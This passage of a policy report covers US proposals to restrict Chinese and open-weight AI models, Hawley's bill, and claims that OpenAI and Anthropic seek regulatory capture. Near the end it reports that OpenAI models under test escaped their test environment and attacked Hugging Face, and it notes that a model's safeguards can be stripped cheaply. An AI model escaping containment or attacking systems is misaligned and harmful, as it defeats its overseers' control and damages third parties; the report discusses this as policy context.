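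If the bill passes and an American downloads a DeepSeek model from Hugging Face a year later, some of the analysis is straightforward. A Chinese company developed the model in China, and the weights almost certainly fall within such a broad definition. The ban has no minimum size and no exception for personal use, research or free software.

It is less clear whether the download is an "importation", because the bill never defines the word. Hugging Face is an American company, and the file may be on a server in the United States. On a narrow reading, the import happened when DeepSeek uploaded the file to that server, and the member only copied it from one American computer to another. On a broad reading, anyone who obtains Chinese technology from abroad through a website is importing it, wherever the website stores it. A federal appeals court held in 2015 that a ban on importing infringing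 "articles" did not cover digital files, but Hawley's bill covers software and intellectual property, so that precedent would be of limited help. The Commerce Department would have had 90 days from enactment to write regulations, which could have settled the question either way.

Prosecutors would also have to prove that the member acted wilfully, which in criminal law usually means knowing that the conduct was unlawful. A member who had joined a thread about the ban would find it hard to claim ignorance. Members who downloaded a model before the ban took effect would be safer, since the import clause does not mention possessing or running one.

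Early press coverage was more definite than the bill's text, which could fairly naturally be read as criminalizing downloads of Chinese models but did not plainly say so. 404 Media's *Senator Hawley Proposes Jail Time for People Who Download DeepSeek* said that someone who "knowingly" downloaded a Chinese model could go to prison, although the bill's word is "willfully", a stricter test. TechSpot warned of penalties of 20 years in prison and $1 million for a download. The Hill's opinion article *While China shares AI beyond the Great Firewall* (2025) more cautiously said that the bill "appears to prohibit" downloading and would face a serious First Amendment challenge.

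The bill also banned exporting AI technology to China, which would have been a second problem for members who publish models. Gupta and Reddie (2025), in *The Hawley Act Threatens AI Innovation*, argued that code an American researcher posted publicly would count as an export if a Chinese organisation downloaded it. The same reasoning would apply to a hobbyist's fine-tuned weights. Gupta and Reddie also pointed out that the bill's definition of AI was broad enough to cover practically all software. They added that Chinese engineers had contributed to standard tools such as PyTorch and vLLM, a program for running language models.

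Gupta and Reddie doubted that the government had the staff to enforce any of this. It would probably have prosecuted few hobbyists. A company that hosts models is a much easier target, and the bill also punished aiding and abetting. Hugging Face would therefore have had a strong reason to delete Chinese models for everyone, and members could have lost access without anyone going to court.

LegiScan showed in July 2026 that the bill was still with the Senate Judiciary Committee, with one sponsor and no amendments. It will lapse when this Congress ends in January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

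### Chinese models in 2026

The idea behind the bill has outlasted it. In June 2026, *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reported that a government panel had approved adding DeepSeek to the Entity List, but the administration was holding off to avoid friction with Beijing. A listing mainly restricts what Americans may send to a company and does not in itself stop them from downloading what the company publishes. Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, is on the list, but Hugging Face still used Zhipu's GLM 5.2 model in July to investigate a break-in by OpenAI's models, because the safeguards on hosted models had blocked the analysis.

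That same month Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which came close to the best American models. *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the administration was considering a ban on Chinese open models and that several large American companies opposed it. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions over distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs. But as of 20 November, officials had not restricted or punished Chinese AI companies, according to AsiaOne's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026). They were discussing a milder plan that would require American companies to state publicly which Chinese models they use.

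Congress has concentrated on government purchases. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, described the China FIREWALL Act, which would bar federal agencies from using covered Chinese models or buying software that relies on them. Section 1651 of the Senate's defence bill would place similar limits on the Defense Department. These would also cover models substantially derived from Chinese ones through fine-tuning, quantization or merging, all of which are routine on r/LocalLLaMA. A member could still make and share a quantized Qwen model, but the Pentagon could not use it. A general ban with the same definition would cover much of what the forum produces.

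The security argument has become stronger since NTIA's report. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House select committee on China, cited an American developer's finding that Zhipu's newest model could build complete cyberattack tools on its own. The developer rated it comparable to an American model judged too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The committees wrote that someone could remove the Zhipu model's safeguards for a few thousand dollars. The committees were arguing for action, and the developer competes with Zhipu, but the report also noted that the government's standards agency had called the model the most cyber-capable open-weight release to date.

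NTIA said this kind of heightened risk could justify restrictions. The risk is a weaker argument for banning American downloads, since a criminal abroad would still have the model and an American company investigating an attack would not. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argued that controls can still work after developers lose control of their weights, but only at the right chokepoints. China may also cut off the supply itself. Uren reported that Beijing was considering restricting exports of its AI technology, including open-weight models.

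### Developer, host or user?

The main difference between these measures is who has to obey them.

| Measure | Developer | Host of the weights | Person running a model at home | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biden's executive order | Reports above 10^26 FLOP | No duty | No duty | Revoked in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act | Documentation, with stricter duties above 10^25 FLOP | No provider duties for hosting another developer's model | No duty for personal use | In force |
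| Hawley's bill | Ban on exports to China | Possible liability for aiding imports or exports | Possible liability for downloading | In committee |
| Section 1651 of the Senate defence bill | No direct duty | No direct duty | No duty; applies to the Defense Department | Proposed |

SB 1047 would also have put its duties on developers, as would three proposals before Congress in December 2026: Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. All three would let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026).

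Only Hawley's bill could have punished someone simply for downloading a model.

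## Do OpenAI and Anthropic use regulation to shut out open-weight models?

On 21 July 2026, an r/LocalLLaMA thread titled "US gov't lobbied by major US labs is about to ban open source models" had a score of 1,286, according to AI Signal's *AI Reddit Digest* (2026). Within a week, another popular thread shared a New York Times report that OpenAI and Anthropic were quietly lobbying for restrictions on open models, while Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, publicly supported open models. One commenter imagined OpenAI's excuse as "we supported Open Weights, but lobbying made it impossible". AINews (2026) gave this thread an activity figure of 1,470 in a recap that combines r/LocalLLaMA and r/localLLM.

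The suspicion is one of regulatory capture, the bending of regulation to serve an industry or its largest firms instead of the public. No known thread sets out the whole argument, but it has roughly four steps:

1. Rules carry fixed costs, which large companies can absorb more easily than small ones.
2. Some rules assume that a developer still controls a model after release, so a developer that publishes weights cannot comply.
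3. OpenAI and Anthropic, which mainly sell access to closed models, ask for such rules.
4. Therefore they ask for them in order to exclude competitors.

The July threads are mostly about what the companies want and why. The member who predicted that legislators could "heavily stifle" open source came closer to addressing costs. Another thread, with a score of 648, included a warning about "de facto bans" on foreign models. That phrase would describe any rule that publishers of weights cannot meet.

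No known comment in these threads defends OpenAI or Anthropic, but some members also distrusted companies on their own side. When Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, announced an Open Secure AI Alliance, commenters pointed out that members such as Adobe, Palantir and DoorDash had little to do with open-source AI. One noticed that the major developers of open models seemed to be missing from the alliance.

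The argument makes a claim about the effects of regulation and a claim about the companies' motives. A company might ask for a rule out of honest fear and still profit from it, or lobby out of self-interest for a rule that hurts nobody. Evidence that a rule would favour OpenAI is therefore only weak evidence of why OpenAI wants it.

### Would the rules favour large companies?

Compliance is a heavier burden for small developers. If testing and paperwork cost $2 million a year, that is 0.01% of revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion and 10% for one that takes in $20 million. *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, makes the same point about mandatory safety testing.

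How much this matters depends on who is exempt. Another $2 million would make little difference to a company that spends $1 billion training a model, and a law can exempt everyone who spends far less, as SB 1047 did. The law firm Mishcon de Reya called an exemption for smaller developers "the right structure", but said AI companies should not set the thresholds alone.

The claim about control after release is right for some duties, such as the watermarking in AB 3211, but wrong for others, such as testing before release, which a publisher of weights can do as well as anyone. The publisher may find the test harder to pass, as under SB 1047, but that disadvantage reflects a real difference in risk.

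Some opponents seem to treat any AI regulation as an attack on open models. In *AI #179 Part 2*, Zvi Mowshowitz complained that they called a bill anti-open-source even when told that it put expensive duties on closed labs and, in practice, none on open models. He had not yet read the bill, so his complaint is better evidence of how people argue about it than of what it would do.

The models at the centre of the 2026 dispute are also far too big for most members to run. Kimi K3, the Chinese model that provoked it, has 2.8 trillion parameters and takes up about 1.4 terabytes even at half a byte per weight. One commenter in the AINews recap called it the first frontier open model they could not run on a Mac with 512 gigabytes of memory. Another thread was a request to Alibaba for models of 27 to 397 billion parameters instead. A rule covering only models like K3 would exempt most models of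 that size for now, but a threshold based on capability would cover smaller models as they improved.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic asked for before 2026

Much of the early evidence cited for the regulatory capture argument came from Altman. In May 2023 he proposed to a Senate subcommittee an agency that would license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could revoke those licences. Techdirt's *Sam Altman Wants The Government To Build Him A Moat* described this as a request for protection against "open source upstarts".

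At the same hearing, Altman said that new laws should not stop smaller companies, open-source models and small-scale researchers from innovating. This exemption seriously weakens Techdirt's reading, but it would protect open models only while they stayed below the threshold. In 2023 they were well behind OpenAI's best model, so the exemption would have done OpenAI little harm. A model as strong as Kimi K3 would probably have needed a licence.

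The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic split over new AI law targeting catastrophic risks* reported that OpenAI opposed the binding rules in SB 1047. Senator Wiener replied that the company had not criticised any specific provision and wanted to leave the matter to Congress, which had yet to act. DailyAI's *Whistleblowers criticize OpenAI's opposition to AI safety bill* quoted two former OpenAI employees, who said of Altman that "when actual regulation is on the table, he opposes it."

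Anthropic asked for amendments that weakened SB 1047. After the Legislature had adopted several of them, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote to Governor Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though the company was not certain of this. Some critics accuse Anthropic of the opposite of what r/LocalLLaMA's members suspect. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes the charge that the company tried to weaken or kill strong safety laws in California, New York and Europe while posing as a supporter of oversight.

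The bill's opponents had money at stake too. Meta and Google fought it alongside OpenAI, according to Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047*, while Elon Musk's xAI supported it. Andreessen Horowitz (2024), a venture capital firm that invests in AI startups, wrote to Wiener that the bill would hinder innovation and investment. Several prominent supporters, such as the film director Adam McKay and the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt, had no models to sell. Their support doesn't show what Anthropic wanted, but it makes the whole campaign for the bill hard to explain as a scheme by closed developers.

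The strongest evidence for the subreddit's view is that OpenAI asked the White House in March 2025 for new restrictions on its Chinese competitors. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI calls on US government to ban DeepSeek*, OpenAI wanted to keep DeepSeek out of government, the military and the intelligence services. It also proposed that the United States and its closest allies ban Chinese models that violated privacy and created security risks. But the same proposals sought relief from "overly burdensome state laws". By then AI companies had changed course and were lobbying for fewer rules, as The New York Times' *Emboldened by Trump, A.I. Companies Lobby for Fewer Rules* reported.

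Wiggers's *OpenAI calls DeepSeek 'state-controlled,' calls for bans on 'PRC-produced' models* (2025) pointed out that it was unclear whether OpenAI meant DeepSeek's online service, its downloadable models or both. The privacy argument, like Hawley's complaint about data, applies only to the online service. OpenAI also argued that the Chinese government could force DeepSeek to manipulate its models to cause harm, and that concern applies to downloaded weights too. Internet Governance Project's *OpenAI's Manifesto* (2025) called the proposals protectionist. That seems fair, because OpenAI wanted lighter rules for itself while asking governments to ban a cheaper rival. But the proposed ban depended on where a model came from, so it would not have covered an open-weight model from Meta.

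Five months later OpenAI published the weights of its GPT-OSS models. Fortune's *OpenAI's open-source pivot shows how U.S. tech is trying to catch up* (2025) connected this change of direction to pressure from Chinese developers. On 21 July 2026 an r/LocalLLaMA user noted, in a thread with a score of 372, that 350 days had passed since the release and asked whether OpenAI would ever publish another open-weight model. The release shows that OpenAI doesn't oppose open weights in principle, but not that it welcomes open models as good as the ones it sells.

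### The lobbying of July 2026

The Trump administration was due to finish a framework for reviewing the most capable AI models by 1 August 2026. The Information reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were lobbying to extend the reviews to rivals such as Meta and Musk's SpaceXAI, and were raising alarms about Chinese open models. Some of the rivals wanted the government to concentrate on OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models were the most capable. Each side preferred rules that would burden the other more. But if reviews make sense for safety reasons, they should cover any sufficiently capable model, whoever built it.

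Anthropic spent nearly $2 million on federal lobbying in the second quarter of 2026, and more in the first half of the year than in all of 2025, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). It lobbied on issues including export controls, cybersecurity and safety standards. The disclosures show the scale of this lobbying, but not what Anthropic's lobbyists said about open weights. In Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models*, an OpenAI spokesperson said that China's progress was "not an argument against openness" and called for a national framework. OpenAI had not explained how open models would fit into that framework.

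On 24 July a group of technology companies published a letter urging Washington not to restrict open weights. Masnick (2026) recounted in *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* that OpenAI and Google signed a few days later, after news coverage had focused on their absence. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had already told Forlini on 23 July that he did not support a ban on Chinese models. Anthropic, which had never released an open-weight model, did not sign.

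### Amodei's proposals and the gap between open and closed models

On 27 July, Amodei (2026) wrote in *Our position on open-weights models* that Anthropic had never advocated banning open-weight models, and called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He conceded that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would protect companies like his from competition, but denied that this was his goal. He also argued that such a restriction would do little for safety, because terrorists and criminals are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

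He asked for three other things:

- tighter controls on selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China,
- a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, and
- mandatory tests before release for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, with less capable ones exempt.

The tests would cover cyber risks, biological risks and alignment risks, meaning that a model might pursue aims its developers did not intend. Amodei wrote that testing would have to be global to work, which means China would have to agree.

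The safety case depends partly on how far open models trail closed ones. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, published in August 2026, put the gap at about six months and said it had been stable for several years. That is consistent with the UK AI Security Institute's estimate. A 20 July thread on r/LocalLLaMA, with a score of 802, discussed an estimate of only a month and a half for Kimi K3, based on tests by the firm Artificial Analysis. These figures may measure different things, because an open model can nearly match closed ones on general benchmarks and still be much weaker at breaking into networks, for example.

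Until open-weight models catch up, a developer can control access to a dangerous new ability. The Next Web reported that Anthropic's Project Glasswing gives vetted organisations early use of its cyber models so they can find and fix weaknesses. Six months is enough to repair a good deal of software, but six weeks may not be. Even six months could be too short in biology. Amodei worries that a capable model could help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while vaccines and other defences take years.

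Supporters of open models reply that closed ones are not especially safe. The July letter, which Willison (2026) quotes at length in *Open letters about AI development*, argued that closed models can also be breached or misused, that relying on a few providers creates single points of failure, and that outsiders can examine open models and improve their safeguards.

The break-in at Hugging Face that month, which the company investigated with a Chinese open-weight model, gave them a good example. OpenAI was testing models with reduced refusals when they escaped the test environment and attacked Hugging Face. Mishcon de Reya noted that OpenAI took about ten days to identify the problem. A thread quoting the claim by Hugging Face's chief executive that a ban "would hurt defenders 10x more than attackers" scored 1,240 on r/LocalLLaMA. The incident shows that closed-weight models can be dangerous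 and that open-weight ones can help defenders. It doesn't support the figure of ten or show what would happen if every criminal had a model as capable as those that attacked Hugging Face.

Masnick objected more sharply to Amodei in his full headline: "It Just Wants To Ban Everything That Makes Them Good." This is exaggerated, but even without a ban, chip controls and a crackdown on distillation would probably leave r/LocalLLaMA's members with fewer strong Chinese models to download. Amodei himself wrote that distillation can bring Chinese models to within a few months of the American frontier. Interconnects called the campaign against distillation regulatory capture because the proposed remedies would greatly benefit the companies asking for them. One r/LocalLLaMA member argued in a thread with a score of 269 that the distillation claim was "overblown". If so, a crackdown would do less for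 security and less to protect Anthropic's business.

Astral Codex Ten took the safety risks seriously but stayed neutral on open weights, expecting governments to react quickly once somebody used an open-weight model in a serious attack. It reported that most AI safety organisations were quietly neutral too. One would expect them to be most outspoken on this issue if they were working for the closed laboratories, as some supporters of open weights suspect.

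### Is competition the motive?

For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues conducted 17 interviews about regulatory capture in January and February 2024. They spoke to congressional staff, academics and people at think tanks and advocacy groups, but did not approach anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose AI. In interviews of 40 to 60 minutes, they asked what regulation should achieve, what companies wanted from it and how companies tried to get it. Two of the researchers then independently sorted the answers into categories.

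Most interviewees feared that companies would obtain weak regulation or none at all. Only three discussed companies using regulation to affect competition, and two of them doubted that this applied to AI. One said AI companies had not yet sold enough to make protection from competitors a goal. The other thought regulatory barriers were irrelevant when a training run costs a billion dollars. A former congressional staffer was closer to the subreddit's view, suggesting that large companies might want to turn their existing practices into law so that competitors had to match them.

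In 15 of the interviews, experts said companies shape policy through agenda-setting, or influencing which problems officials discuss, and 13 named direct advocacy. Developers of open models also used direct advocacy. Two experts mentioned Cédric O, a former French official who co-founded the open-weight developer Mistral and lobbied for it to get an exemption in the EU AI Act. Most interviewees did not think companies had already captured American AI policy.

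The sample was small, and the researchers found some of the interviewees through people they knew. The interviewees were outsiders giving opinions about companies' intentions, and one of their reasons is now out of date. Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public while cheap open models threatened their prices. Both companies had much more reason to fear open competitors in 2026 than when the interviews took place.

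In an October 2022 email to OpenAI's board, Altman proposed publishing a model that could run on consumer hardware. He wrote that this would discourage others from releasing similar models and make it "harder for new efforts to get funded". The email came to light in a lawsuit and is quoted in Willison (2026). It shows that Altman saw value in keeping rivals out, though here he proposed to do so by giving away a model rather than through regulation. This makes a competitive motive for his later proposals more believable, but it does not show that he had one.

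The case against Anthropic is weaker. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused the company in October 2025 of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). But The Next Web noted that Amodei had worried for years about losing control of published weights, so he didn't invent the argument when Kimi K3 appeared. Even if his worry is sincere, it may also be convenient, and Anthropic has had no commercial reason to question it.

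A company's support for rules that would be expensive for itself is better evidence of its motives than its statements. In 2026 Anthropic endorsed a Massachusetts bill that required independent tests for catastrophic risks every six months and let the state's attorney general sue developers that broke the rules. Weeks later OpenAI endorsed a version without either provision, according to Axios. Competition alone doesn't easily explain Anthropic's choice, though a company that already tests its models heavily would find the stricter bill easier to comply with than most would. OpenAI's choice is consistent with its opposition to SB 1047 and its 2025 proposals. It has usually wanted light rules for itself and has been most willing to ask for restrictions when they targeted Chinese AI.
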